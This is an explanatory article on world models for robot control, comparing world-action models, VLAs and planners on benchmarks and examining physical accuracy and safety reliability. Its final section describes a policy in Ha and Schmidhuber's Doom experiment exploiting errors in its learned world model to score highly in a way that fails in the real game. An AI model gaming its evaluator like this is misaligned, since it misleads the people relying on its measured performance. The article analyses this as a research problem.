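A world-action model, such as Cosmos 3 in policy mode, predicts the next video frames as well as the robot's next movements. If the instruction is to put a cup on a shelf, a VLA outputs only the arm's movements, while a world-action model also outputs a short video of the cup rising towards the shelf. The robot needs only the movements, so some systems never turn the predicted frames into pictures. The video matters more during training, because the network is penalised for misjudging what happens to the cup as well as for choosing the wrong movement. Ordinary video can supply much of this training, even without recorded actions.

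VLAs can learn from video of people too, but they need a substitute for the missing robot actions. NVIDIA trained the VLA GR00T N1.7 on recordings from head and wrist cameras with hand tracking. Increasing these recordings from 1,000 to 20,000 hours more than doubled average task completion.

Both kinds of model usually predict a chunk of several movements at once. The robot carries out some or all of the chunk and takes new pictures, and then the model predicts again. In *Cosmos 3*, a chunk is 32 movements at 15 per second, or about two seconds of motion. A long chunk gives the model time to compute the next one. But if the cup slips early in the chunk, the arm may keep lifting without it until the robot takes new pictures.

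### Trying out actions inside the model

A world model can also control a robot without proposing any actions itself. A search program generates many possible sequences of actions, the model predicts where each would lead, and the robot starts carrying out the best one.

Meta's V-JEPA 2-AC (2025) is a good example. Meta trained the underlying model, V-JEPA 2, on more than a million hours of internet video. It then trained a predictor that takes actions into account, using less than 62 hours of robot recordings from DROID. The user gives the system a picture of the goal, and the search looks for actions with the lowest cost:

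cost(actions) = | F(E(current image), actions) − E(goal image) |

E and F are the encoder and predictor from the JEPA loss described earlier. The program starts with random action sequences, keeps the ones with the lowest cost, generates new sequences close to those, and repeats. After the robot makes the first movement, the program searches again from a new image.

Meta tested the system on robot arms in two laboratories that were not in the training data. It picked up and placed unfamiliar objects with success rates of 65 to 80 per cent, which is impressive after 62 hours of robot data. But the tasks were short, and Meta supplied pictures of intermediate stages, such as the object in the gripper, as well as the final goal. Planning was also slow, at about 16 seconds per action, so a task of 20 actions would take more than five minutes.

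Comparing images is a crude way to judge progress, because a gripper hovering in front of a cup can look much like one holding it. Motus2, which the Beijing company ShengShu released in September 2026, uses a learned score instead. According to *Motus2如何让世界模型形成反馈闭环* (具身研习社, 2026), a single model generates several possible actions, predicts a video of each result, and scores how far each would advance the task. If a light bulb jams as the robot screws it in, the model can compare turning harder, changing the grip and backing off half a turn. ShengShu also uses the scores in further training to make good actions more likely.

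DeepTech深科技's *机器人开始学会“三思而后行”？* (2026) reports that this raised task success to 75 per cent. A weakness of the design is that the same weights propose the actions, predict the results and grade them, so an error about how light bulbs behave could get through all three steps.

### Three leaderboards

NVIDIA ran each policy ten times on each of RoboLab's 120 simulated tasks. All the policies in the table had received specialised training on DROID.

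| Policy | Kind | All tasks, specific instructions | All tasks, vague instructions | Complex tasks, specific | Complex tasks, vague |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos 3 | World-action | 39.7% | 20.6% | 29.4% | 4.1% |
| Cosmos 3 without mixed action training | World-action | 30.2% | 16.7% | 21.8% | 7.1% |
| π0.5 | VLA | 28.1% | 15.2% | 14.7% | 5.3% |
| DreamZero | World-action | 23.9% | 14.9% | 10.6% | 4.1% |

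Cosmos 3 beat π0.5 by 11.6 percentage points over 1,200 trials, a gap far too large to be due to chance. NVIDIA calculates that about 1,000 trials are enough to measure a success rate near 90 per cent to within two points either way. For a success rate of 40 per cent, the margin is about three points.

This does not show that predicting video makes a better policy. DreamZero also predicts video, and it did worse than π0.5. The copy of Cosmos 3 without mixed action training beat π0.5 by only 2.1 points, which could be chance. So video pretraining followed by training on DROID brought Cosmos 3 roughly level with a good VLA, and most of its lead came from mixed action training, which used recorded actions from many different bodies. The policies also differ in size and training data, so a fair test would train the same network on the same recordings with and without video prediction.

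Vague instructions cut Cosmos 3's success rate by almost half compared with specific ones. In an example from NVIDIA's *RoboLab*, the specific instruction is "Grasp the yellow banana and place it inside the red bowl", and the vague one is "Put the fruit in the bowl". People at home are much more likely to give the vague version. On complex tasks with vague instructions, Cosmos 3 succeeded in only seven of 170 trials and π0.5 in nine, so neither model has a meaningful lead there.

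*What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* points out that NVIDIA's own staff run the RoboLab tests. RoboArena is more independent, because anyone with a suitable robot can give two policies the same real-world task and choose the better one without knowing which is which. On 30 May 2026, Cosmos 3 was first with 1,870 points and Spirit v1.6 was second with 1,785. But Cosmos 3's score was based on 20 comparisons and had a standard deviation of 122 points, so its first place is very weak evidence that it is the best policy.

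DreamZero's result on RoboArena is better evidence for world-action models. DreamZero scored 177 points higher than π0.5, and the standard deviations were only 38 points for DreamZero and 24 for π0.5. The scores came from 211 comparisons for DreamZero and 799 for π0.5. NVIDIA says that RoboLab rankings correlate strongly with RoboArena's, but the two benchmarks rank DreamZero and π0.5 in opposite orders. RoboArena's ranking is more reliable here because it comes from tests on real robots.

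In June 2026, Cosmos 3 also ranked first on MolmoSpaces, a simulated benchmark of picking, placing, opening and closing. It succeeded in 39.0 per cent of trials on the "oracle" measure, which usually counts a trial as a success if the robot completes the task at any point, even if it then undoes it. NVIDIA used the same weights and settings as on the other two benchmarks, so it did not tune the policy specifically for MolmoSpaces.

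### The models of late 2026

*Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026) announced NVIDIA's GR00T 2 on 9 November 2026. Unlike GR00T N1.7, it is a world-action model. According to *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？* (易, 2026), NVIDIA pretrained it on about 403,000 hours of first-person video of people, 10,000 hours of demonstrations with handheld grippers and 23,500 hours of remotely operated robots, so about 5 per cent of the data came from robots. Adding more human video raised measured progress on 72 real-robot tasks from 50 to 70 per cent.

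NVIDIA then tried GR00T 2 on 50 tasks that the robot had not performed before. It succeeded 40 per cent of the time without any demonstration of the task, 71 per cent after fine-tuning on one demonstration, and 95 per cent after five. The five demonstrations took less than three minutes of robot time, and fine-tuning took about half an hour on one graphics card.

The 95 per cent is a strong result for a shared base, since a factory that repeats one job all day can easily record five demonstrations. It is much weaker evidence for a single checkpoint, because a household robot that gets an unfamiliar request every hour would perform closer to the 40 per cent.

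NVIDIA also tested whether the robot could learn a task when all the demonstrations of it came from people. The robot lined a laboratory funnel with filter paper and wetted it in 65 per cent of attempts. It still needed some general recordings of its own movements, to fit the model to its hardware.

ShengShu's Motubrain 2.0 comes closest to a single checkpoint for robots. ShengShu released it on 25 November, according to *世界模型* (冀, 2026). 雷峰网's *直播 25 天训出一个模型，五项登顶，一群 00 后的 Physical AI 实验* describes it as a world-action model with 20 billion parameters, built on ShengShu's video generator Vidu. ShengShu trained it on about 2 million hours of internet video and 500,000 hours of people and robots handling things. The model converts each body's movements into the same 55 numbers, measured relative to the main camera. To control a robot in real time, it uses four denoising steps instead of 30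 and computes the next chunk of movements while the robot carries out the current one.

ShengShu says developers will be able to run Motubrain 2.0 on two types of robot without fine-tuning it for each task. The company has not yet adapted the model to other types.

The company streamed the 25 days of pretraining live, including its mistakes. Early on, the success rate on real robots fell as training continued. The team found that one batch of data had the "open gripper" and "close gripper" labels swapped, and restarted training from scratch. Later, it added the full dataset without adjusting how often the model sampled each source, and success dropped from 62 to 45 per cent. Developers rarely publish this kind of information, and it shows how easily a data error can spoil a model that many robots might share.

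Motubrain 2.0 scored 49.95 on four of the five abilities in RoboDojo, a benchmark for general robot policies. Including the fifth, "Open", lowers its score to 41.28. If all five count equally, it scored about 6.6 on Open. *RoboDojo* (2026) describes the eight Open tasks as new requests that call for skills the model has practised in other contexts. A general model needs this ability most, so the score of 49.95, which leaves it out, makes Motubrain 2.0 look better than it is.

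Runway's *Praxis-1* is an open-weight world-action model that builds on the company's video pretraining to control real robots. Hydra-0 predicts movement as the paths of points across an image. Li and colleagues reverse the usual direction of prediction by giving the model an object's path from a human demonstration and having it predict a robot movement that would produce that path. A small added network converts the prediction into commands. The recordings used to train this network can include failures, because a failed grasp still shows which commands produced which movement. Li and colleagues call this approach a proof of concept. They also use Hydra-0 to test other robot policies.

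| Model | Method | Shared base or single checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2-AC | Planning | Shared video encoder, with one checkpoint for both laboratories |
| Cosmos 3 policy | World-action | Shared base, specialised on DROID |
| DreamZero | World-action | Shared base, specialised on DROID for RoboLab |
| Praxis-1 | World-action | Shared base, from Runway's video pretraining |
| GR00T 2 | World-action | Shared base, with fine-tuning for its best results |
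| Motubrain 2.0 | World-action | Close to a single checkpoint, for many tasks on two types of robot |
| Hydra-0 | Prediction and world-action | Shared base, with extra weights trained for control |

Even Motubrain 2.0 is general only within robotics. Its results are no evidence that the same weights could also drive a car.

### General-purpose models as robot controllers

Models not built for robots have now overtaken these policies on two of the benchmarks. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, in September 2026. 易 reports that in an October NVIDIA study, it completed 74.8 per cent of RoboLab's tasks, using software that let it control the simulated arm. Cosmos 3's best score was 39.7 per cent. On RoboDojo, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9, compared with 41.28 for Motubrain 2.0. 雷峰网 compares Motubrain with the older Fable 5.1, which scored 27.6, although Fable 5.2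 had already been out for more than two weeks.

These results weaken the case that a robot needs a model trained to predict video. GPT-6 Astra may have learned a lot about how objects move, but it controls a robot without generating video of the result. It is particularly good at tasks that depend on memory. *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (2026) reports 737 successes in 800 simulated trials (92.1 per cent), compared with 60.8 per cent for the best policy on the benchmark's leaderboard.

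Speed is the biggest problem. In the RoboLab study, GPT-6 Astra took an average of 18.56 seconds to choose each action, about 285 times as long as π0.5 according to *LEASH* (2026). That delay is acceptable for moving a banana but too long for catching a falling cup. GR00T 2 Turbo, a smaller version for humanoid robots, takes about 0.12 seconds.

GPT-6 Astra also struggles with fine movements. In a test described in *LEASH*, it reliably placed a block in a bowl but did badly at fitting a puzzle piece. In *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), it had to write code to make a robot hand pick up a toy. A script written by people worked every time, but the model's code failed, even after the model reviewed its failures and a person gave it a hint.

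For now, the best approach seems to be pairing a slow model that plans with a fast one that controls the robot's movements. NVIDIA paired GR00T 2 with a reasoning model that planned each job, checked progress and dealt with dropped parts. Together they assembled each of three kinds of toy in 97 or 98 of 100 attempts, compared with 71 to 84 for GR00T 2 alone.

The fast model doesn't have to predict video. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), the fast model was π0.5, a VLA. GPT-6 Astra, a separate model, checked each plan π0.5 proposed before the robot acted on it, and supplied or corrected 14.4 per cent of the steps. Cosmos 3's reasoner has no access to what its own generator is producing, which is a practical argument against putting everything in one network.

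### What a working robot needs

Even the best success rate on a benchmark can be far too low for a job. Suppose a packing robot handles 1,000 items in a shift. At 40 per cent, roughly the success rate of Cosmos 3 on RoboLab and of GR00T 2 on new tasks, it would fail 600 times. At 95 per cent, GR00T 2's rate after five demonstrations, it would fail 50 times, and at 97.5 per cent, the rate in the toy assembly tests, it would fail 25 times. Whether 25 failures are acceptable depends on their consequences. A worker can pick up a dropped box in seconds, but a badly connected cable may stop the line or go unnoticed until a customer finds it.

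Homes need fewer repetitions but more variety. If a robot puts away 20 dishes and succeeds with each one 95 per cent of the time, it has only a 36 per cent chance of finishing without a mistake:

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

It also has to understand vague requests and work around children and pets, which none of these success rates measure.

Proving that a robot is highly reliable takes many trials. If a robot completes n trials without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Showing that it fails less than once in 1,000 attempts therefore takes about 3,000 successes in a row, under conditions like the real job's. ShengShu ran an unusually large test of 5,624 real-robot trials, but divided them among 19 checkpoints, or about 300 each. That many trials can show whether training is going well, but not whether a robot is ready to work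 unsupervised.

易 concludes that neither GR00T 2 nor Fable 5.2 has yet shown that it can run reliably for long periods in a complex factory. Precise movement, touch, force control and error recovery all still need a lot of engineering. Robots that do one well-rehearsed job, with a person nearby to deal with failures, are a much more realistic use of these models today than general household robots.

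## Does it learn the laws of physics or only how things look?

A robot that plans with a world model relies on the model to get the physics right. The model's prediction of a thrown ball, for example, can be wrong in three ways. The predicted ball might do something visibly impossible, such as stopping in mid-air. It might follow a smooth, believable arc that peaks at twice the right height. Or the model might predict ordinary throws well but a much faster one badly, because it learned what throws usually look like rather than the rule they follow.

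Video models now avoid most of the errors that people notice, but they do much worse when researchers measure the motion in their videos. The clearest experiments on whether models learn physical rules used small models and found little sign that they had. This matters a great deal for a general model, because a rule for falling objects would apply even to things nobody has filmed, whereas a model that only remembers how cups fall may not be able to predict how a sofa falls.

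### Does it look right?

*Cosmos 3* includes a human evaluation called Cosmos HUE, in which each model generated five videos for each of 100 prompts. An AI system wrote up to 20 yes-or-no questions per prompt, and human reviewers added questions about faults it had missed. Two people answered each question for each video, and a reviewer settled disagreements.

On the questions about physical laws, real video scored 90.5, ByteDance's Seedance 1.5 Pro scored 88.4 and Cosmos 3 Super scored 85.4. Real video can't break the laws of physics, so it must have lost 9.5 points because some questions were unclear, some clips didn't fit the questions or raters made mistakes. Seedance was only 2.1 points below real video, and Cosmos 3 was 5.1 below.

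That is a very good result, but it only covers errors people can see. Few viewers would notice a ball falling 10 per cent too slowly.

Handling objects is harder. In NVIDIA's Human World Bench, people judged videos of 180 first-person scenes of hands at work. They checked whether each video followed the instruction and whether the objects, contact and hands behaved properly. Cosmos 3 Super averaged 71.9 per cent on the two checks, ahead of Google's Veo 3.1 at 67.8. The larger version of the previous Cosmos model scored 38.7, so progress has been fast.

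### Does it match what really happened?

*Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2026) compares generated videos with real recordings. Its benchmark, Physics-IQ, contains 66 experiments, such as a row of falling dominoes with a rubber duck in the middle. The researchers filmed each experiment twice from three angles, producing 396 eight-second videos. A model receives either the first three seconds of a video or only the last frame of that opening, usually with a written description, and generates the remaining five seconds.

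Software then finds where the picture changes in each video and compares the two areas:

overlap = area that moves in both videos ÷ area that moves in either

If a real ball and a generated ball each cross 1,000 pixels and share 600 of them, the overlap is the 600 shared pixels divided by the 1,400 that either ball crosses, or 0.43. Physics-IQ combines three versions of this measure, which cover where things move, when they move and how much, with a direct comparison of the pixels. Two real videos of the same event never match perfectly, so the match between them counts as 100.

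The best model in the original tests scored 29.5. Cosmos 3 Super scores 59.7 when given three seconds of video and 43.8 when given a single image. These scores rose to 63.4 and 48.9 when NVIDIA generated several videos and had a separate model pick the best.

These scores depend on more than physics, though. *Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026) audited the benchmark and corrected possible errors in 57.6 per cent of its samples. Of the 198 prompts, 69 were unclear or wrong. In 59 videos, the software had picked up movement unrelated to the experiment.

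Rädsch and colleagues then scored six models on the corrected version, using a single starting image. Grok Imagine Video came first with 34.8 and Cosmos 3 Nano came fourth with 29.1. In September 2026 StrucPhysVideo had the best score of 17 models on the corrected version, 45.5, according to its developers' paper, *StrucPhysVideo* (2026).

A low Physics-IQ score can be misleading because the benchmark assumes a fixed camera, so a model loses points for panning across a scene even if the physics is perfect. With the original prompts, OpenAI's Sora 2 scored 40.6 on the corrected version in October 2025 but averaged 15.7 in April 2026. Clearer prompts raised the later score to 26.5, largely by stopping the camera from moving.

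Some of the physics in a generated video may also come from the prompt. On the original version of the benchmark, Rädsch and colleagues measured 21.7 for Cosmos 3 Nano with the original prompts and 27.8 with clearer ones. NVIDIA reports 40.2, using prompts that an AI system had refined over several rounds. If such a prompt describes what will happen next, the score partly measures the language model that wrote it. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) gives the example of an apple, which may fall because the model has learned about gravity or because the prompt described the fall.

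### When a blurry prediction scores higher

A more basic problem is that Physics-IQ compares each generated video with one recording, although many experiments can turn out in more than one way. Li and Wang (2026) found in *What One Sample Cannot See* that this comparison can give worse videos higher scores.

Researchers cut the number of denoising steps in five video models to two. The videos became blurred and objects tended to stop moving too early, yet CogVideoX's Physics-IQ score rose from 0.301 to 0.356. The researchers detected no drop in score for the other four models, including Cosmos 3 Nano.

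Suppose a ball is equally likely to roll one metre left or one metre right. A good model would predict each outcome half the time. It would pick the wrong side half the time and be two metres off, so its average squared error would be 2. A model that always predicts the ball will end up in the middle, which never happens, is always one metre off, so its average squared error is 1.

Scoring a video on where things move can instead favour keeping an object still, even when it will probably move. Physics-IQ gives full marks when neither the real nor the generated video shows motion. If an object has a 70 per cent chance of moving and a generated movement would overlap the real one by 0.3 on average, showing the movement scores an average of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, while keeping the object still scores 0.30. With that overlap, showing movement gives a higher average score only when the object is at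 least 77 per cent likely to move.

Li and Wang's solution is to generate two videos, x₁ and x₂, and take into account how much they differ. With y as the real recording and d as the distance between two videos:

error = ½[d(x₁, y) + d(x₂, y)] − ½d(x₁, x₂)

If we measure the rolling ball's error by ordinary distance instead of squared distance, the good model has an average error of 0.5 and the model that always predicts the middle has an error of 1. When Li and Wang rescored the video models with a version of this formula, two-step generation made all five worse. CogVideoX's score fell from 0.737 to 0.607, and Cosmos 3 Nano's fell from 0.725 to 0.609.

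This correction is convincing, and it matters for planning. A self-driving car approaching a pedestrian has to plan for the person stepping out and for the person waiting, and a blurred average of the two doesn't help. Some of the progress on Physics-IQ may still be real, but a higher score is good evidence of better physics only if the videos still vary as much as real outcomes do.

### Is the motion numerically right?

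Researchers don't need a matching recording if they measure the generated motion and check it against a known law. *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) did this with 40 tasks on topics including mechanics, light, liquids, melting and magnetism.

One task is a ball thrown at 45 degrees. If it leaves at speed v and lands at the height it started from, with gravity g and no air resistance, then

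distance = v²/g

peak height = v²/4g

so the peak height should be a quarter of the distance, whatever the speed. A ball that lands 200 pixels away should rise 50 pixels. The researchers don't need to know how large a pixel is in metres or how fast the video plays, because both cancel out. In other tasks, two pendulums of equal length should swing in time even if one weight is heavier, and a rolling wheel should move forward at the speed its rotation implies.

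Gao and colleagues tested eight models, including Cosmos 3 Super, on 1,280 videos. The best model scored 57.76 out of 100. Some of the lost points may come from videos whose objects were too inconsistent to measure, rather than from wrong physics. An AI model first rated each video on this consistency, and any video rated below 80 could earn at most 12 points.

Measuring whether a video obeys physics is still much more reliable than asking an AI model. Gao and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-5.5 correctly answered 88.4 per cent of questions about objects but only 64.6 per cent of questions about physics. *QuantiPhy* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness across more than 3,300 video questions with numerical answers. The models tested often sounded plausible but got the quantities wrong, and they relied more on remembered facts than on the video.

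### What happens outside the training range?

A model could pass all these tests by remembering enough similar scenes, so to find out whether it has learned a rule, researchers have to know exactly what it has seen. In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) controlled this by training video models from scratch on only simulated moving shapes.

The simplest videos showed a ball moving at constant speed, which obeys

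new position = old position + speed × time

Other videos showed two balls colliding or a ball falling in an arc. Each model received the first three frames, enough to work out the speed, and generated the rest. Software then measured how far the generated speed was from the correct one.

For speeds and sizes within the training range, the largest model tested on all three kinds of motion had an error of 0.012 for motion at constant speed. The measurement itself accounted for about 0.010 of that, so the predictions were almost perfect. Outside the range, the error was 0.427, about 36 times as high. A model that had learned the formula would also have been accurate for a faster ball. Neither larger models nor more data reliably reduced this error, even when Kang and colleagues increased the training set from 30,000 videos to 3 million.

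The models seemed to copy the most similar example from their training. A model trained on fast balls moving in both directions could make a slow ball reverse direction for no reason. A model trained on red balls and blue squares could turn a red square into a ball. Colour had the most influence on which example the models copied, followed by size, speed and shape.

The models did much better with new combinations of familiar things. Kang and colleagues built scenes from eight kinds of object, four at a time, which allows 70 combinations. They tested the models on ten combinations left out of training. With six combinations in the training data, 67 per cent of the test videos looked physically wrong. With 60 combinations and ten times as many videos, 10 per cent did.

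This supports broad training, because many rare events on a road, such as a lorry facing the wrong way, are new arrangements of familiar objects. But it also suggests that a general model may work in many situations because it was trained on many, so its predictions could fail without warning in a truly new one.

The experiment is now two years old, and its largest model had 456 million parameters, compared with 64 billion for Cosmos 3 Super. Since then, scores on Physics-IQ have doubled, and Veo 3 has solved visual puzzles that nobody trained it to solve. These results make it less likely that large video models only copy the nearest training example. They don't settle the question, because nobody can list everything in hundreds of millions of internet clips to be sure which tests fall outside the training data.

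### Perfect orbits, wrong gravity

Not every failure can be explained by blurry pictures or confusing colours. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on the coordinates of planets rather than on images. They took the idea for the test from the history of astronomy. Johannes Kepler could predict where planets would go from the shapes of their orbits, but Isaac Newton later found the law of force that explains those shapes and also applies to much else.

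Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems using Newton's laws. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict each planet's next position from earlier positions. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in position, even for solar systems it hadn't seen.

The law it should have recovered is

F = G × m₁m₂ / r²

Here F is the force between the sun and a planet, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. If the distance doubles, the force falls to a quarter.

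To test for this, the researchers trained the model further to output the force on a planet at each point of its orbit. They gave it 1 per cent of the true forces in our solar system as examples. A model that relied on Newton's law should have needed only a few examples to predict the rest, but this model predicted them poorly.

They then trained it on forces from 10,000 solar systems. They used symbolic regression, which searches for the formula that best fits a set of numbers, to find the law implied by its answers. They repeated the search on five samples of solar systems, which they called galaxies.

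| Source | Force is proportional to |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | m₁m₂ / r² |
| Model, galaxy 1 | [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/r + m₂) |
| Model, galaxy 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| Model, galaxy 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| Model, galaxy 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Model, galaxy 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

None of the five formulas makes physical sense, and no two are the same. When a comparison model received the masses, positions and velocities directly, it recovered Newton's law for every galaxy.

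That comparison is not entirely fair. For a planet of mass m orbiting a sun of mass M, the acceleration is

a = F/m = GM/r²

A planet's own mass cancels out when calculating its motion, so a heavy planet and a light one follow almost the same path. Knowing the mass would therefore barely help a model predict paths, and the model may have almost no way to work it out. The force does depend on the planet's mass, but only the comparison model was given that mass.

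Missing masses can't fully explain the result, because three of the model's five formulas omit distance, which the model could calculate from the coordinates. The model must somehow represent how a planet's acceleration changes with distance, or its predicted orbits would be wrong, but further training on forces did not turn that information into a consistent law.

Vafa and colleagues found a possible reason by testing models on the board game Othello. Models trained to predict the next move nearly always chose a legal one. When the researchers trained them further to reconstruct the board, the models often got some pieces wrong, but the incorrect board still allowed the same legal moves as the real one. The models had kept enough information to predict the next move but had lost some of the rest.

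Google DeepMind's proof that capable agents must learn a world model doesn't contradict the orbit study, because the proof covers only a single environment. The study suggests that excellent predictions in one task may be a poor guide to what a general world model can do in another.

Building some physics into a model can help. Vafa and colleagues point to a 2023 study by Lemos and colleagues, who put Newton's laws of motion into the design of a neural network. After training on orbits, that network did yield the correct law of gravity.

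### Learning from solved equations

Scientists and engineers already have equations for many physical systems, and programs called solvers that work out the results step by step. Solving them can be slow, so some researchers train neural networks to imitate the solvers. Polymathic AI, a research group, trains models across many kinds of equation, including those for fluids and waves. A simple example is the equation for a wave on a string:

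∂²u/∂t² = c² × ∂²u/∂x²

Here u is the string's height at position x and time t, and c is the speed of the wave. The equation links how quickly the string accelerates to how sharply it curves.

These models avoid some of the problems of video because they receive quantities such as height or pressure directly, and developers can compare every predicted number with a solver's answer. Developers can also use the solver to test a model on cases they know are outside its training data, which they can't do with internet video. For example, they can train a model on wave speeds from 1 to 2 metres per second and test it at 3. Given the results with balls and planets, accuracy between 1 and 2 is not good evidence that the model will be right at 3.

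### Letting a physics engine do the physics

If a video model can't guarantee the laws of motion, a developer can leave them to a program that can. A physics engine calculates how objects move from their shapes, masses and speeds, and games and engineering software have relied on such engines for decades. In a hybrid system, the engine calculates what happens and a generative model draws it:

next state = engine(current state, action)

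next frame = generative model(next state, earlier frames)

If a cup falls 0.8 metres from a table, the engine calculates that it lands after about 0.4 seconds at about 4 metres per second. The generative model adds the kitchen, the light and the reflections. A developer can also read the impact speed from the engine, whereas a video model only shows the fall.

Few world models can supply such numbers. *From Generation to Simulation*, a 2026 review of 200 papers, found that only six of the 163 papers presenting a working system let other software look up objects' states or physical properties while the simulation ran. Physics engines were a main contribution in 17 per cent of all the papers, compared with 62.5 per cent for user control over the simulation. These percentages measure what researchers have worked on, not how well it works, but they help explain why physical accuracy lags behind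 visual quality.

Fysiverse, which a team led by Zhang Lihua of Fudan University released in July 2026, is a hybrid of this kind, as 冀 reports. So is Sim-Transfer, one of NVIDIA's specialised versions of Cosmos 3. Zhang's company also makes a differentiable physics engine, which can work backwards from a bad result to show which inputs to change. If a simulated robot throws a ball short of a basket, the engine can calculate how to change the throw, while an ordinary engine would only show the miss. Zhang expects the different approaches to merge eventually, but has a stake in that as the founder of a physics-engine company.

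A hybrid's predictions can only be as accurate as the description of the scene it starts from. Some methods tested in *PhysLoop* (2026) rebuild each scene from a single frame and a written description before simulating it. A single frame doesn't show how fast a ball is rolling, how heavy it is or how slippery the table is. If the system guesses these wrongly, the engine's result will be wrong even if its calculations are precise.

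The generative model can also draw the cup a few centimetres from where the engine correctly placed it. This error matters most when a company wants to use the simulation as evidence of safety. Developers can check for it by comparing the cup's position in the finished video with the engine's figure, which isn't possible with ordinary video generation.

Physics engines are also specialised. One built for solid objects handles collisions well but not melting ice or a magnet moving through a coil, both of which appear in Gao and colleagues' tests. No engine has an equation for whether a pedestrian will step off the kerb. It makes sense for a driving simulator to use a physics engine to calculate how the car skids and a learned model to predict what the people around it might do.

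## How far can its predictions be trusted when safety depends on them?

A robotics company can often use a world model to find out which of two policies works better without running either on a robot. Predicting how often the better one will fail is much harder, and researchers have not yet shown that a world model can estimate the rate of a rare, dangerous failure. Errors grow as a prediction gets longer, and they tend to be worst in the situations that matter most for safety.

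### How small errors grow

In a rollout, each prediction is the starting point for the next. In training, the earlier frames usually come from real recordings. When the model runs alone, each small mistake becomes part of the scene it predicts from, and it has had little practice with flawed scenes. A simple formula describes the build-up:

next error = L × current error + new error

Here L is the factor by which the situation multiplies an existing error at each step. If the model also adds 1 millimetre of error to a cup's position at every step, the total after 60 steps is 6 centimetres when L is 1 and about 35 centimetres when L is 1.05. When L is 0.9, the error never exceeds 1 centimetre. L is low for a ball settling at the bottom of a bowl and high for a cup teetering on the edge of a table, so the same model can be accurate for a minute in one scene and wrong within seconds in another.

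Other errors are sudden, such as a pedestrian vanishing. Suppose each frame has a 0.1 per cent chance of a serious error, independent of the other frames. Two minutes of video at 24 frames a second contains 2,880 frames, and the chance that all of them are clean is

0.999²⁸⁸⁰ ≈ 0.06

So about 94 per cent of these videos would contain a serious error, even though 99.9 per cent of frames are fine.

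Real errors aren't independent, because some scenes are harder than others and one bad frame makes the next more likely to be bad. The videos in this example have an average of 2.88 bad frames each. If all the bad frames were in one-tenth of the videos, the other 90 per cent would be clean. An engineer therefore needs more than the average error rate to work out how many simulations are usable.

*GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how generated robot video deteriorates over 40 seconds. With Stable Video Diffusion, an older generator, PSNR fell from 14.05 decibels in the first eight seconds to 6.88 in the last eight, so the squared error grew about fivefold. Memory helped a lot. A version of Wan 2.1 that always kept the first frame and a condensed history scored 17.41 in the last eight seconds, compared with 13.37 without the memory.

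Developers can also train a model on its own output, but this may teach it the wrong physics. Suppose the model draws a cup 3 centimetres too far to the left. In the recording, the gripper closes on the cup's real position and lifts it, so the model learns that a gripper can lift a cup it should have missed. *RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) found that models trained this way made plausible videos but followed actions less closely.

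One solution is to add noise to recorded frames during training and have the model partly remove it in one step. The model then predicts from these slightly flawed frames, which stay close to what really happened. In some training examples, it predicts directly from the noisy frames. Both parts helped long videos from the robot's wrist camera stay realistic.

### Where the training data is thin

Training reduces a model's average error over its data. If a situation appears in one clip out of 100,000, the model can get it badly wrong with almost no effect on that average. Driving data comes mostly from people who drive safely, so it contains many examples of drivers steering round a barrier and very few of drivers steering into one.

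*ReSim* (Yang, Chitta and colleagues, 2025) showed that driving models trained only on real driving tended to predict a safe outcome when given a dangerous manoeuvre. For instance, they kept the car on the road when the steering should have taken it off. This is the worst kind of error for a safety test, because it makes a bad policy look harmless.

To fill the gap, Yang and colleagues used CARLA, a conventional driving simulator in which crashes harm no one. They added 88,000 CARLA clips, some with randomly chosen steering and speed, to about 4 million clips of real driving. People who compared videos of dangerous manoeuvres preferred those from the resulting model, ReSim, to those from competing models, both for realism and for following the requested path.

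The extra data also helped with ordinary driving. On 540 clips from a Waymo dataset that the model hadn't trained on, the gap between the requested path and the generated one fell from 1.18 to 0.86. The best possible score is roughly 0.58, which is what real footage gets on the same measure.

Yang and colleagues then used ReSim to choose between two driving policies in 300 difficult scenes where one policy failed and the other succeeded. ReSim generated a video of each plan, and a separate model scored the videos. This method got a driving score of 74.1, compared with 69.7 when ReSim had trained without the CARLA clips and about 47 for either policy alone. Always choosing the successful policy would have scored 94.2. Training on simulated crashes helps, but a model can learn from them only the kinds of crash that CARLA can produce.

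### When a policy exploits the errors

A policy that trains inside a world model learns whatever earns a high score there, including tricks that work only because the model is wrong. In Ha and Schmidhuber's 2018 Doom experiment, the policy found ways of moving that stopped the predicted monsters from firing. In a version of the model with very little randomness, it survived for about 2,100 time steps, but in the actual game it lasted about 190, slightly less than an agent that moved at random.

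Adding randomness to the model made the tricks unreliable. The controller scored lower in this harder model but learned a much better policy. It survived for about 920 steps in the model and about 1,100 in the actual game.

A planner can exploit errors without any training, just by trying many plans and choosing the one with the highest predicted score:

predicted score = real score + model error

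Suppose a planner compares 800 plans that would each succeed half the time, and the model's estimates of their success rates have random errors with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The plan with the highest estimate will have a predicted success rate of about 82 per cent, on average, but will still succeed only half the time. Comparing more plans widens this gap, because the largest overestimate tends to grow with the number of plans.

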